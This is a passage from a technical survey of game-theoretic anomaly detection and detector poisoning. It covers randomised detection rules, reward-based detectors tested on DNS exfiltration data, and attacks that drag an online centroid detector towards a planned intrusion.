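How they generated the first kind of distribution helps explain this pattern. Apart from the event with the specially chosen probability, the most common event typically has a probability of about 0.04. If $\Lambda$ is below about 4.6 bits, the attacker can therefore use any event alone, and no detector can beat random flagging. At 8 bits, the events that the attacker can use alone make up only about 1% of normal behaviour. A hard detector with a 5% limit can flag all of them, so randomising helps less.

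The simulations solve the game exactly, with $P$ and $\Lambda$ known, and use no real normal data or attacks. So they show how much randomising improves the guarantee in such a game, but not how often the required divergence occurs in practice.

### Low-density rejection through two-class classification

To use low-density rejection on real data, a defender needs to know which observations are least probable. Estimating the density is difficult with many features, but a two-class classifier can rank observations by density without estimating it explicitly. In 2006 El-Yaniv and Nisenson proved that, for a finite list of events, low-density rejection solves a two-class problem in which the second class is uniform and the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit. The 2010 paper turns this idea into an algorithm for continuous data.

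If the second class has constant density $u$, the ideal score at $x$ depends only on the ratio $p(x)/u$, where $p$ is the density of normal data. Ranking by score is therefore the same as ranking by density. Given $n$ normal examples with $d$ features, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the space into cells with sides of length $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ and keep only the cells that contain a normal example.
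2. Generate $n$ artificial points, each time choosing one of these cells at random and then a random position inside it.
3. Train a classifier to separate the normal examples from the artificial points, using a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss.
4. Set a threshold so that slightly less than a share $\delta$ of the normal examples score below it.
5. Flag new observations that score below the threshold or fall in an empty cell.

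These points stay close to the normal data, which avoids filling a huge space with uniform points. Unlike the invented attacks of the previous section, they do not represent what an attacker might do, and no player moves them. If the two-class method converges to the ideal classifier as the sample grows, the detector converges to low-density rejection. El-Yaniv and Nisenson add tiny random noise to the scores to handle regions of constant density. When an entire region of this kind lies at the threshold, the limiting detector accepts it as normal to keep false alarms within the allowed rate.

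They also prove that low-density rejection is the best hard rule for continuous data under a condition like the one for finite events. The condition applies to any two regions that are equally probable under normal behaviour but differ in volume, so that the larger has a lower average density. If a permitted attack puts more probability on the denser region, the attacker must also be able to shift enough of that probability to the larger one.

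The cells are a problem when there are many features because they hardly shrink as data accumulate. With 10,000 examples, their sides have length 0.1 for two features but 0.66 for twenty. Setting a smaller size by hand leaves more cells empty, and normal observations that fall in empty cells cause false alarms. The share of training points that are alone in their cells gives a rough estimate of how often this will happen. If 300 of 10,000 points are alone, about 3% of new normal observations will set off an alarm before the classifier is applied. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest using the smallest cells that leave few points alone, but they treat the best size as an open question.

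### A worst case over normal behaviour

An older method also prepares for the worst case but assumes that the unknown is normal behaviour. In 2002 Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and Jordan, in *Robust Novelty Detection with Single-Class MPM*, introduced the single-class minimax probability machine. The defender knows only the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of normal data and wants to keep false alarms below $\delta$ for every distribution that has them. A linear detector that flags $x$ when $w^\top x<b$ meets this requirement exactly when

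$$w^\top\mu-b\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\,\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

Among the detectors that satisfy this condition, the method chooses the one whose boundary is furthest from the origin, measured in standard deviations. Like the one-class support vector machine, it can use a kernel to produce a curved boundary.

The guarantee can be very conservative. For $\delta=0.05$, the boundary must be at least 4.36 standard deviations from the mean. If the data were Gaussian along that direction, 1.64 would be enough, and a detector with its boundary at 4.36 would flag fewer than one normal observation in 100,000. An attacker could operate anywhere between the two boundaries without being detected. The method guarantees nothing about missed attacks, because its worst case does not include an attacker.

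The mean and covariance also have to be estimated from data, so Lanckriet and colleagues allow for errors in both. Uncertainty about the mean raises the required distance, and uncertainty about the covariance adds a constant to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$, which regularises it. They tested the method on two-class benchmark data, training on 80% of one class and treating the other class as novelties, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

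The minimax detector was competitive with the one-class support vector machine. On one class of the breast cancer data, it missed 5.9% of novelties with 1.9% false alarms, compared with 9.2% and 3.4% for the support vector machine. The guarantee at this setting held, but it allowed up to 86% false alarms, which is too loose to be informative. On one class of the sonar data, the detector's false alarm rate was 37.4%, above the guaranteed limit of 10%. This was possible because Lanckriet and colleagues did not allow for error in the estimated mean in these tests.

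They also tried a two-class support vector machine with uniformly scattered artificial points. On one class of the breast cancer data, it did slightly better than the minimax detector, missing 0.9% of novelties with 4.3% false alarms. On the other class, one setting missed 89.2% with 38.2% false alarms. These failures are not direct evidence against El-Yaniv and Nisenson's later algorithm, because it places artificial points only in occupied cells, while the points here filled the whole box around the data.

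Kwok (2007), in *Class of Single-Class MPMs for Novelty Detection*, reports that the minimax machine misses many outliers in practice because it is too conservative in raising alarms. Lanckriet and colleagues had reported the opposite, few missed outliers and many false alarms, when they did not allow for errors in the covariance. The two papers use "false negative" in opposite senses, so they may disagree partly over terms. Either way, a defender can tighten the boundary by accepting a weaker guarantee, as the breast cancer result illustrates.

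### Does the defender know what is normal?

El-Yaniv and Nisenson assume in their main results that the defender knows $P$, which a real defender has to estimate. They reply that the results still limit what is possible. If a defender who knows $P$ cannot guarantee a miss rate below 71%, as in the two-event example, a defender with a finite sample cannot either.

Estimating a false-alarm threshold is fairly easy. If the defender sets a 5% threshold on 1,000 held-out normal examples, the real false-alarm rate will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of the target. The randomised rule depends on the probabilities of individual rare events, which are harder to estimate. With 100 examples, an estimated probability of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.03, so the rule that flags the rare event half the time could easily have a false-alarm rate of 6.5% instead of 5%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson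 leave extending randomised rules to finite samples for future work.

Better estimates would not remove a more basic objection. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that low-density rejection of continuous data depends on the units in which the defender records them, even if it knows $P$ perfectly. If an invertible function $f$ changes the units of a single feature, the density changes to

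$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Stretching the scale lowers the density and compressing it raises the density, although the data contain the same information. Suppose that payments follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that small payments are the most common. With a 5% limit, low-density rejection flags payments above 3.0. If the defender records the logarithm of each payment instead, the same rule flags payments below 0.04 or above 4.8. The defender therefore flags a payment of 4 only on the first scale and a payment of 0.01 only on the second.

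Le Lan and Dinh also show that a change of coordinates can make every observation equally dense, or even reverse the ranking of densities. They conclude that the defender needs to state its prior knowledge about anomalies explicitly. Their result is consistent with El-Yaniv and Nisenson's theorem for continuous data, because the theorem's condition on the attacker refers to volume, which also depends on the coordinates. A defender who relies on the theorem must therefore justify assuming that attacks satisfy the condition in one coordinate system and not another. The finite version avoids the problem only if the data are already discrete, since dividing continuous data into bins involves the same choice of coordinates.

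### How far must an attack differ?

The limit $\Lambda$ is harder to justify than $P$, because normal data contain no information about it. El-Yaniv and Nisenson acknowledge this and suggest two ways to set it. In biometric authentication, a defender could measure how much people differ, and perhaps find that 99.9% of the population have a divergence of at least 10 from any given user. A defender with a few labelled attacks could estimate the divergence from those.

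The biometric proposal works better against an intruder who behaves naturally than against one who practises imitating a particular user. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that the divergence limit is appropriate when the attacker cannot eavesdrop, but Kloft and Laskov expect attackers to be able to collect roughly the same normal data as the defender. A few old attacks are not enough to set the limit either, since a new attacker may stay closer to normal behaviour than earlier ones did.

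The limit also constrains the attacker less as the events become finer. Splitting the rare event in the earlier example into two lowered the guaranteed share of attacks caught from 29% to 22%, although normal behaviour had not changed in any important way. With continuous data the limit does not constrain the attacker, who can achieve any divergence by repeating almost the same observation. If normal data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an attack that stays within an interval of width 0.001 at its centre has a divergence of 11.3 bits. This exceeds the suggested biometric gap of 10, yet each observation looks ordinary. The linear program is therefore most convincing where the possible events are few and fixed in advance.

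A model can also limit the attacker by what the attack must achieve. *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection* (2024) models an attacker who tries to steer a vehicle off course without being noticed. As in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, the players compete over the miss rate and the detector has a false-alarm limit, but the attack must also reach a minimum level of success. An engineer can probably estimate how large a deviation would be dangerous more easily than they can estimate a divergence in bits. The next section develops this idea further with detectors built from the attacker's rewards.

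El-Yaniv and Nisenson also point out that their defender has to decide after each observation, which makes the problem unusually hard. In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025), a detector watches a sequence of states, and its error probabilities fall faster the further the attacker's behaviour diverges from normal. In the two-event example, suppose the defender waits for ten independent observations from the same source and raises an alarm if at least four are the rare event. Normal users set off this alarm 1.3% of the time, while an attacker who has to keep a divergence of 1 bit in each observation sets it off at least 93% of the time. The detector needs no randomisation, but an intruder who can do the damage with a single observation will have succeeded before the alarm is raised.

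## Detectors built from the attacker's rewards

An intruder who behaves almost exactly like a normal user is hard to detect but may achieve very little. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game leaves out this trade-off because it counts every undetected attack the same, and only a divergence limit keeps the attacker away from normal behaviour. Other games give each observation $x$ a reward $R(x)$, the amount an attacker would gain by producing it, such as the quantity of data stolen or the size of a fraudulent payment. This reward gives the attacker a reason to behave unusually.

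### A reward and a cost of getting caught

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio consider a defender who observes one user at a time. With probability $\pi$ the user is an attacker, who chooses $x$ freely. Otherwise the user is normal, and $x$ comes from a fixed distribution $P$ that both players know. The defender may use any rule for flagging observations, and may choose the rule at random. If $r(x)$ is the resulting probability of an alarm at $x$, the expected payoffs are

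$$U_A(x,r)=R(x)-c_D\,r(x),$$

$$U_D(x,r)=-U_A(x,r)-K\,\mathbb{E}_P[r(x')],\qquad K=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,c_F .$$

Here $c_D$ is the attacker's penalty for getting caught and $c_F$ is the defender's penalty for a false alarm. The factor $K$ also depends on the ratio of normal users to attackers.

In this model, the attacker keeps the reward even if caught. This fits a malicious phone app, which earns money until the app store removes it and then loses its future advertising income, but not spam, because a blocked message never reaches anyone. The attacker's cost of being caught, $c_D$, is also the same for every attack, whereas a tax evader's fine usually depends on the amount hidden.

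False alarms reduce only the defender's payoff, so the game is not zero-sum. However, the false-alarm term does not depend on the attacker's choice of $x$, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the two payoffs sum to zero without changing the attacker's best replies. The original game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, which a linear program can solve, and the defender's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The equilibrium rule also maximizes the payoff the defender is guaranteed whatever the attacker does.

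### Random thresholds on the reward

With $n$ possible observations there are $2^n$ hard rules. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only $n+1$ of them: the rules that flag every observation whose reward reaches some threshold, and the rule that never flags anything.

1. Both payoffs depend on the defender's mixture of rules only through $r(x)$.
2. At an equilibrium, $r(x)$ never falls as the reward rises. If the attacker uses two observations, they must give it the same payoff, so the more rewarding one must carry a higher risk of an alarm. If the attacker never uses an observation, flagging it would only cause false alarms.
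3. A random threshold can produce any $r(x)$ that rises with the reward.

(The proof deals separately with observations that normal users never produce, since flagging those costs nothing.)

To illustrate the equilibrium, suppose three observations have rewards 1, 2 and 4 for the attacker and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under normal behavior. One user in five is an attacker, the defender loses 2 for each false alarm and an attacker loses 4 when caught, so $K=8$.

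| Reward | Probability under normal behaviour | Probability of an alarm | Probability that the attacker chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

Every choice gives the attacker an expected payoff of 1, so the attacker has no reason to change. The defender has no reason to change either, because flagging the observation with reward 2 gains $4\times0.4=1.6$ from caught attacks and loses $8\times0.2=1.6$ to false alarms, and the gain and loss for reward 4 are also equal. To produce these alarm probabilities, the defender sets the threshold at 4 half the time and at 2 a quarter of the time, and otherwise flags nothing. The defender's expected loss is 2, compared with a worst-case loss of 2.8 for the best hard rule, which flags only reward 4.

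The same balancing gives the general formulas. If the rewards in increasing order are $R_1<R_2<\dots$, then inside the range of thresholds that the defender uses, threshold $R_i$ has probability $(R_i-R_{i-1})/c_D$. Where the alarm probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the attacker chooses $x$ with probability

$$Q(x)=\frac{K}{c_D}\,P(x).$$

The attacker imitates normal behaviour, but only on the most rewarding observations. In the example, it chooses reward 2 twice as often as reward 4, as normal users do.

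The alarm probabilities in this example are unique, though several mixtures of rules can produce them. The attacker's payoff can vary between equilibria when the costs tie. For example, if a false alarm cost 10/3 instead of 2, the defender would lose 2.67 at every equilibrium, but the attacker could get anywhere from 1 to 2.

#### A server with a hundred possible attacks

Dritsoula and colleagues also solve a larger case, where a user can access a server up to 100 times and an attacker gains 1 per access. Normal users' access counts follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One user in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if caught, and the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. Under the formulas, the attacker makes at least 23 accesses, and the defender flags even a user with 100 accesses only 64% of the time.

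The alarm rate at 100 accesses is only 64%, even though normal users practically never make that many, because 64% is already enough to make 100 accesses no better for the attacker than 23. A defender who suspected that some attackers were careless could always flag users who make 100 accesses, with almost no false alarms. The equilibrium rule guarantees a result against the worst attacker but does not exploit a weaker attacker's mistakes. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest first using other methods to catch attackers with predictable habits.

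They also use the game to estimate how much a new sensor helps. The defender at first counts only visits to a valuable server, then also measures how many of a user's connections fail. The second feature helps most while the attacker does not know about it. Once the attacker knows and adapts, most of the benefit disappears, but the defender still does better than with one feature.

### Why a fixed boundary can fail

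The decision boundary of Nash logistic regression is linear, so it cannot match every reward function. Suppose a fraudster's reward is the number of payments times their size. One payment of 9 and nine payments of 1 are both worth 9, while five payments of 5 are worth 25. A defender cannot flag only the last of these with a linear classifier, because $(5,5)$ is the midpoint between $(1,9)$ and $(9,1)$, and any linear rule that flags the midpoint also flags at least one of the endpoints.

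The features cause this fault, not the logistic loss. If the features are the logarithms of both numbers, the boundary "reward equals 10" becomes a straight line, which logistic regression can represent. But the defender has to know the reward function to choose those features. The filter would also still be deterministic, so an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it.

### A reward only for undetected attacks

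Petrova and colleagues change two features of this game. First, the attacker gets its reward only if the detector misses the attack, so its expected gain is $(1-r(x))R(x)$. Second, the defender has a hard false-alarm limit $\delta$ instead of a penalty. The defender commits to a randomised detector, chosen to minimise the attacker's best expected gain.

If the detector sees exactly what the attacker did, the solution has a simple formula. Suppose that the defender wants to hold the attacker's gain to at most $V$. Then every observation must satisfy

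$$(1-r(x))R(x)\le V,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x)\ge 1-\frac{V}{R(x)} .$$

Flagging more often than this would use up the false-alarm allowance without lowering $V$. The best detector is therefore

$$r(x)=\max\!\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{V}{R(x)}\Big).$$

Only $V$ remains to be found. A smaller $V$ requires more alarms, so the defender wants the smallest value that the limit allows. Bisection finds it:

1. Start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit equal to the largest reward.
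2. Take the midpoint as $V$ and compute the false-alarm rate $\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)]$.
3. If the rate exceeds $\delta$, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise it becomes the new upper limit.
4. Repeat until the limits nearly meet, then use the upper one, which always respects the false-alarm limit.

Take the same rewards, 1, 2 and 4, and the same normal probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with $\delta=0.1$. The first midpoint is 2, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, so $V$ can be lower. The next is 1, which gives 17.5%, so $V$ must be higher. The search then tries 1.5, 1.75 and 1.625 and closes in on 1.6. The exact value comes from

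$$0.2\Big(1-\frac V2\Big)+0.1\Big(1-\frac V4\Big)=0.1,$$

which gives $V=1.6$ and alarm probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Detector | Alarm at reward 1 | Alarm at reward 2 | Alarm at reward 4 | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10% of everything at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Best deterministic rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward-based detector | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

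All three detectors have a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%. Low-density rejection would choose the deterministic rule here. This rule makes the largest attack impossible but lets the attacker take a reward of 2 every time.

This detector is unique wherever normal data can occur, provided that the limit is too low for the defender to flag every rewarding observation. Any other detector that held the attacker to $V$ would have to flag at least as often everywhere and more often somewhere, which would exceed the limit. The result depends on the defender being free to choose any alarm probability at every point. Unlike the uniqueness theorem for the static prediction game, it requires no regularisation and no matching of the players' losses.

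The attacker's matching strategy differs slightly from the one in the earlier game. To leave the defender without a better detector, the attacker must choose observations with rewards above $V$ in proportion to $P(x)/R(x)$. In the example, it takes the reward of 2 in 80% of attacks and the reward of 4 in 20%. It still follows normal behaviour, but it uses high-reward attacks less often because stopping one prevents a larger loss for the defender.

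### When the attack mixes with a user's activity

A detector often cannot measure an attack separately from normal activity. Petrova and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads stolen files to a Dropbox folder that the computer's owner also uses. The detector records only the total uploaded each hour, and $r$ gives the probability of an alarm for each total. If the attacker uploads $a$ and the user uploads a random amount $b$ with distribution $P$, the overall probability of an alarm is $\mathbb{E}_{b\sim P}[r(a+b)]$. The simple formula no longer works because the defender cannot work out the attacker's reward from the total.

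Mixing with the user's uploads can also make things harder for the attacker. Suppose the user uploads 0 or 1 unit with equal probability, the attacker adds 1 or 2, and the false-alarm limit is $\delta=0.1$. Normal totals never exceed 1, so the detector can flag anything larger without causing false alarms, and it can flag a total of 1 a fifth of the time. An attacker who adds one unit succeeds only if the user uploads nothing and the detector raises no alarm, so its expected gain is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. If the attacker could replace the user's upload with its own, it would gain 0.8. *Optimal Strategies for Detecting Data Exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers* (Durkota, Lisy and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction between insiders, who know a computer's usual uploads and may be able to replace them, and outsiders, who first have to learn them.

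#### A linear program and a neural network

Petrova and colleagues give two algorithms for the mixed case. The first divides the feature space into cells and solves a linear program for the alarm probability in each cell. The program minimises $V$ while ensuring that no attack gains more than $V$ on average and that false alarms stay within $\delta$. A smoothed estimate of the distribution of normal data keeps the solution from overfitting the sample.

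The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With one feature, the researchers could use 1,000 intervals, and the program took 0.1 seconds. With five features, they could use only four intervals per feature, and the program took 31 minutes.

The second algorithm, which they call EDA, trains a neural network whose output is the alarm probability. Each round works as follows:

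1. The algorithm searches for the attack that gains most against the current network, by sampling possible attacks and improving each in small steps.
2. It adjusts the network to flag that attack more often, with a penalty for false alarms above the limit.
3. It raises the weight of this penalty if there are too many false alarms and lowers it if there are fewer than the limit allows.

Training produces many networks, some with too many false alarms. The final detector picks randomly between two of them. Its false-alarm rate is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of picking each. The attacker does not know which network it will face, so its best gain is at most the same weighted average of its best gains against each.

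The researchers first tested both algorithms on artificial data where the detector observed the attack exactly, so they could compare the results with the formula. With five features, the linear program's detector let the attacker gain over 15% more than the optimum. The neural network's detector let the attacker gain only 6.46% more even with twenty features, but it took more than 14 hours to train. For mixed observations, the neural network again did better than the linear program as the number of features grew, but there was no exact solution to compare against. The network's training is also not guaranteed to converge, and it relies on an approximate search for the best attack.

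### Smuggling data out through DNS

The main test used Domain Name System (DNS) queries, which computers send to look up internet addresses. An attacker can hide pieces of stolen data in the names being looked up. Petrova and colleagues took 20,000 anonymised real queries and grouped those for the same domain within 20 seconds. Each group had three features: the total length of its queries, their total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks) and the number of special symbols. The attacker's reward was length times entropy, a rough measure of how much data an attack could carry.

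They used half the data for training, a quarter to set thresholds and make similar choices, and a quarter for the final test. The false-alarm limit was 5%. They compared against four standard anomaly detectors, which use only the normal data and not the reward. To attack each detector, they sampled 30,000 possible attacks and kept the one with the highest expected gain. The last column of the table shows the chance that this attack gets through, which is its expected gain divided by its full reward.

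| Detector | Attacker's expected gain | Reward of that attack if undetected | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | 58.75 | 146.69 | 40% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 51% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 46% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 57% |

The attacker could expect to smuggle out 46% more against the best standard detector than against EDA. EDA and the isolation forest each caught the attacker's best attack about 60% of the time, so they would have scored equally well on a test that counted only missed attacks. EDA did better because it pushed the attacker towards a smaller attack.

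The test used real queries but simulated attacks, and the simulated attacker had the same reward that EDA was trained against. The results therefore show how much it helps to know the attacker's reward, but not how well EDA works when the defender guesses it wrongly. The attacker's search was also approximate. When the researchers repeated it 10,000 times against EDA, the best gain ranged only from 58.37 to 58.75, so the search was consistent, but random sampling could still have missed a stronger attack.

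### What the defender has to know

None of these detectors learns from examples of attacks, because the reward function takes the place of a second class. For card fraud or stolen data, the defender can often measure the attacker's reward from the observation itself. The gain from exploring a network to prepare for a later attack is much harder to quantify.

Petrova and colleagues' detector needs only relative rewards. If every reward doubles, $V$ doubles and the alarm probabilities stay the same. Errors in the relative rewards matter, but the formula limits their effect. If no true reward exceeds its estimate by more than 50%, the attacker's gain cannot exceed $1.5V$. In the example, if the middle observation is worth 3 instead of the estimated 2, the attacker gains $0.8\times3=2.4$, which is 50% more than the defender planned for. A defender who knew the true rewards could have limited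 the gain to 2.18.

In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, the scale of the rewards also matters, because the defender has to compare them with the cost of getting caught. The defender also needs to know how common attackers are. A hard limit on false alarms removes that need, but the defender then has to decide how many false alarms it can accept.

### Several possible attackers

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) model a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants. As in the Bayesian prediction games, the defender has a prior, here over $m$ types of attacker, where type $i$ has probability $\mu_i$. An attacker of type $i$ gains $g_i(x)$ if the detector misses its attack $x$ and loses $l_i(x)$ if the detector catches it. Both can depend on $x$ in any way, which removes the assumption that an attacker keeps its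 reward when caught, an assumption they consider unreasonable for bank fraud.

The earlier derivation carries over. To hold type $i$ to an expected gain of $G_i$, the defender needs $(1-r(x))\,g_i(x)-r(x)\,l_i(x)\le G_i$. The lowest alarm probability that does this for every type is

$$r_G(x)=\max\!\Big(0,\ \max_i\frac{g_i(x)-G_i}{g_i(x)+l_i(x)}\Big).$$

With one type, $g=R$ and $l=0$, this is Petrova and colleagues' formula. With $g=R$ and $l=c_D-R$, it gives $(R-G)/c_D$, the alarm probability in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues. The defender then chooses the limits $G_1,\dots,G_m$ to minimise

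$$\pi\sum_{i=1}^m\mu_iG_i+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[c_F(x)\,r_G(x)\big],$$

where the cost of a false alarm may now depend on the observation. This is a convex problem with $m$ unknowns, however many features the data have. To apply the result, the defender draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and flags $x$ if $r_G(x)\ge t$.

The formula also works with a hard false-alarm limit in place of a cost, so the three-observation example can show the effect of the prior. Suppose one type of attacker has rewards 1, 2 and 4, as before, the other has rewards 1, 4 and 2, and neither gains anything if caught. If the second type has a probability below two thirds, the best alarm probabilities are still 0, 0.2 and 0.6, which limit the first type's gain to 1.6 and the second's to 3.2. Above two thirds, the best alarm probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0, which limit the gains to 4 and 2. When the types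 are equally likely, the attacker's average gain is 2.4. A defender who prepared for a single attacker with the average rewards, 1, 3 and 3, would flag each of the last two observations a third of the time, and the attacker's average gain would be 2.67.

#### Learning the limits from data

Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender can train this detector without knowing $P$, $\pi$ or the prior. The defender replaces the averages in the objective with sample averages and solves a linear program. As the sample grows, the probability that this gives an exactly optimal detector approaches 1 exponentially fast, though the rate can be slow in unfavourable cases.

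The sample has to include attacks labelled by type, because the defender estimates $\pi$ and the prior from their frequencies. A defender with only normal examples can still use the formula, but has to set those probabilities by judgement.

They illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. Their single type of attacker gains the amount of the payment if it goes undetected and nothing otherwise, so the detector is again $r(x)=\max(0,1-G/R(x))$. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its amount. When this fraction is 0.006, the detector flags a payment of €700 about 90% of the time, so the limit $G$ is about €70. When the fraction is 0.074, it flags the same payment about 10% of the time, so $G$ is about €630.

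The illustration shows how the cost of false alarms changes the detector. It does not measure how well the detector catches real fraud, because it replaces the recorded frauds with an imagined attacker. It also does not test the Bayesian part, because the attacker has only one type.

A defender with no past data can adjust the limits as it goes. After an attack by type $i$ at step $t$, it lowers $G_i$ by $1/\sqrt t$, which makes the detector stricter towards that type. After a normal observation that risked an alarm, it raises the limit responsible for the risk. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the total extra loss over $T$ steps, compared with the best fixed detector, grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, and that this bound does not depend on how many observations are possible. However, the defender must learn after every decision whether it faced an attack and, if so, by which type,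 even when it missed the attack. A bank might find this out from customers' complaints, but a network operator may never hear about an intrusion that succeeded.

With the prior, the defender needs to know less about the attacker's reward, but it still has to specify the gains and losses of every type it considers possible. The limits $G_i$ do not apply to an attacker who wants something not on that list.

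## Attacks on the data from which a detector learns

The detectors in the last two sections learn normal behaviour from honest data or have it specified from the start. A detector that keeps learning after deployment may be trained on poisoned data, because operators commonly retrain on data they haven't checked. A poisoner has hardly any opportunity to influence a detector that is fitted once to checked data, but gets a new one every night if the detector retrains on whatever arrived that day, and small changes add up. A one-class detector also has no labels that could conflict with a planted example.

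*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who wants to make a full water tank overflow by having its sensor report a very low level. The detector would normally flag such a reading. But it retrains periodically on readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker can start with slightly false readings and make them less accurate after each retraining. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies poisoning of autoencoders that train online in the same kind of plant.

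Some detectors also store old examples and train on them again at every update to avoid forgetting earlier behaviour. *METANOIA* (2025) presents an intrusion detector of this type and acknowledges that replaying old data makes it more sensitive to poisoning. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that a single corrupted entry keeps doing harm because every later update draws on the stored data.

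### Why a simultaneous game leaves poisoning out

Suppose the attacker plans an attack $z$ and can change the training data from $x$ to $\dot{x}$ beforehand. The attacker's cost is

$$\theta_A(w,\dot{x})=\ell_A\big(f_w(z),+1\big)+\rho_A\,\Omega_A(x,\dot{x}).$$

At a Nash equilibrium the attacker takes the model $w$ as given, so the loss does not depend on $\dot{x}$. If the attacker's objective penalizes tampering at all, the best response is to leave the data unchanged, and the defender trains on clean data.

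For example, suppose that 95 normal observations have an average of 0 and a detector flags anything more than 1 unit from its centre. An attacker planning an attack at 1.04 first adds five training points at 1. If the centre stays at 0, the detector still flags the attack. If the defender computes the centre after the points are added, as the mean of all 100, it lies at 0.05, and the detector misses the attack because it is only 0.99 away.

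Poisoning therefore requires a model that depends on the training data. Replacing $w$ in the attacker's cost with $W(\dot{x})$, the model trained on $\dot{x}$, gives the attacker a reason to tamper. The static prediction game does not need this replacement, because its altered data represent messages that the filter would classify.

This order of moves is the reverse of that in evasion, where the defender commits to a model and the attacker adapts. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, show how much the order can matter. They study tools that people use to alter their photographs before posting them, in order to spoil any face-recognition model trained on them. The person posting is the poisoner and cannot change a photograph once someone has copied it, while the trainer can wait for better methods. Fawkes, a tool released in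 July 2020, no longer worked against a model published in March 2021. The trainer can also use only old photographs, since faces change slowly. An operator of an intrusion detector cannot rely on old data, because normal traffic changes too much.

Some poisoning games are simultaneous, but in them the defender chooses how to learn rather than a finished model. In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), the defender chooses the strength of a filter that removes training points far from the centroid. The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so the paper approximates a mixed one. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the attacker decides whether to attack while the defender decides whether to deploy protection. Training still comes after both choices, and the payoffs include its result.

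### Dragging a centroid towards an attack

Kloft and Laskov work out how much an attacker can achieve against a centroid detector that updates after every observation. The detector starts with a centre $c_0$ computed from clean data and a fixed radius $\theta$. It ignores any observation outside the sphere and learns from any observation inside it. With a window of $n$ training points, the update is

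$$c_{i+1}=c_i+\frac1n\,(x_i-x_{\text{old}}),$$

where $x_{\text{old}}$ is the point that the new one replaces. They keep the radius out of the training because an attacker could otherwise poison that as well.

The attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre but can only add data. The aim is to move the centre until the sphere includes the planned attack $z$. If $u$ is the direction from $c_0$ to $z$, with length 1, the relative displacement

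$$D_i=\frac{(c_i-c_0)^\top u}{\theta}$$

measures progress in radii. An attack 1.2 radii from the original centre needs a displacement of 0.2.

The attacker's best single move is to send $x_i=c_i+\theta u$, the point on the edge of the sphere nearest the target. The detector would ignore any point outside the sphere, and any other point inside it would move the centre less far toward the target.

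The effort this takes depends on what the detector forgets. If it keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the last, and after $i$ attack points

$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\le\ln\!\Big(1+\frac in\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\ge n\,(e^{D_i}-1).$$

The attacker's effort grows exponentially with the displacement, as Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006. But a detector that never discards old data also adapts more and more slowly to the legitimate changes that retraining is meant to track.

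With a fixed window, every attack point has equal weight. If the detector removes an average point each time ($x_{\text{old}}=c_i$), the displacement is exactly $D_i=i/n$. The table shows the number of attack points needed when $n=1{,}000$.

| Displacement in radii | All data kept | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

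For small displacements the two are almost the same. None of the real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested required a displacement of more than about 0.18, so unlimited memory would hardly have helped against them.

#### Choosing which point to forget

Removing a random point gives the same result on average, $i/n$, which Kloft and Laskov (2010) had already stated in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. Removing the oldest point doesn't help either, since the attacker knows in advance which point will be removed.

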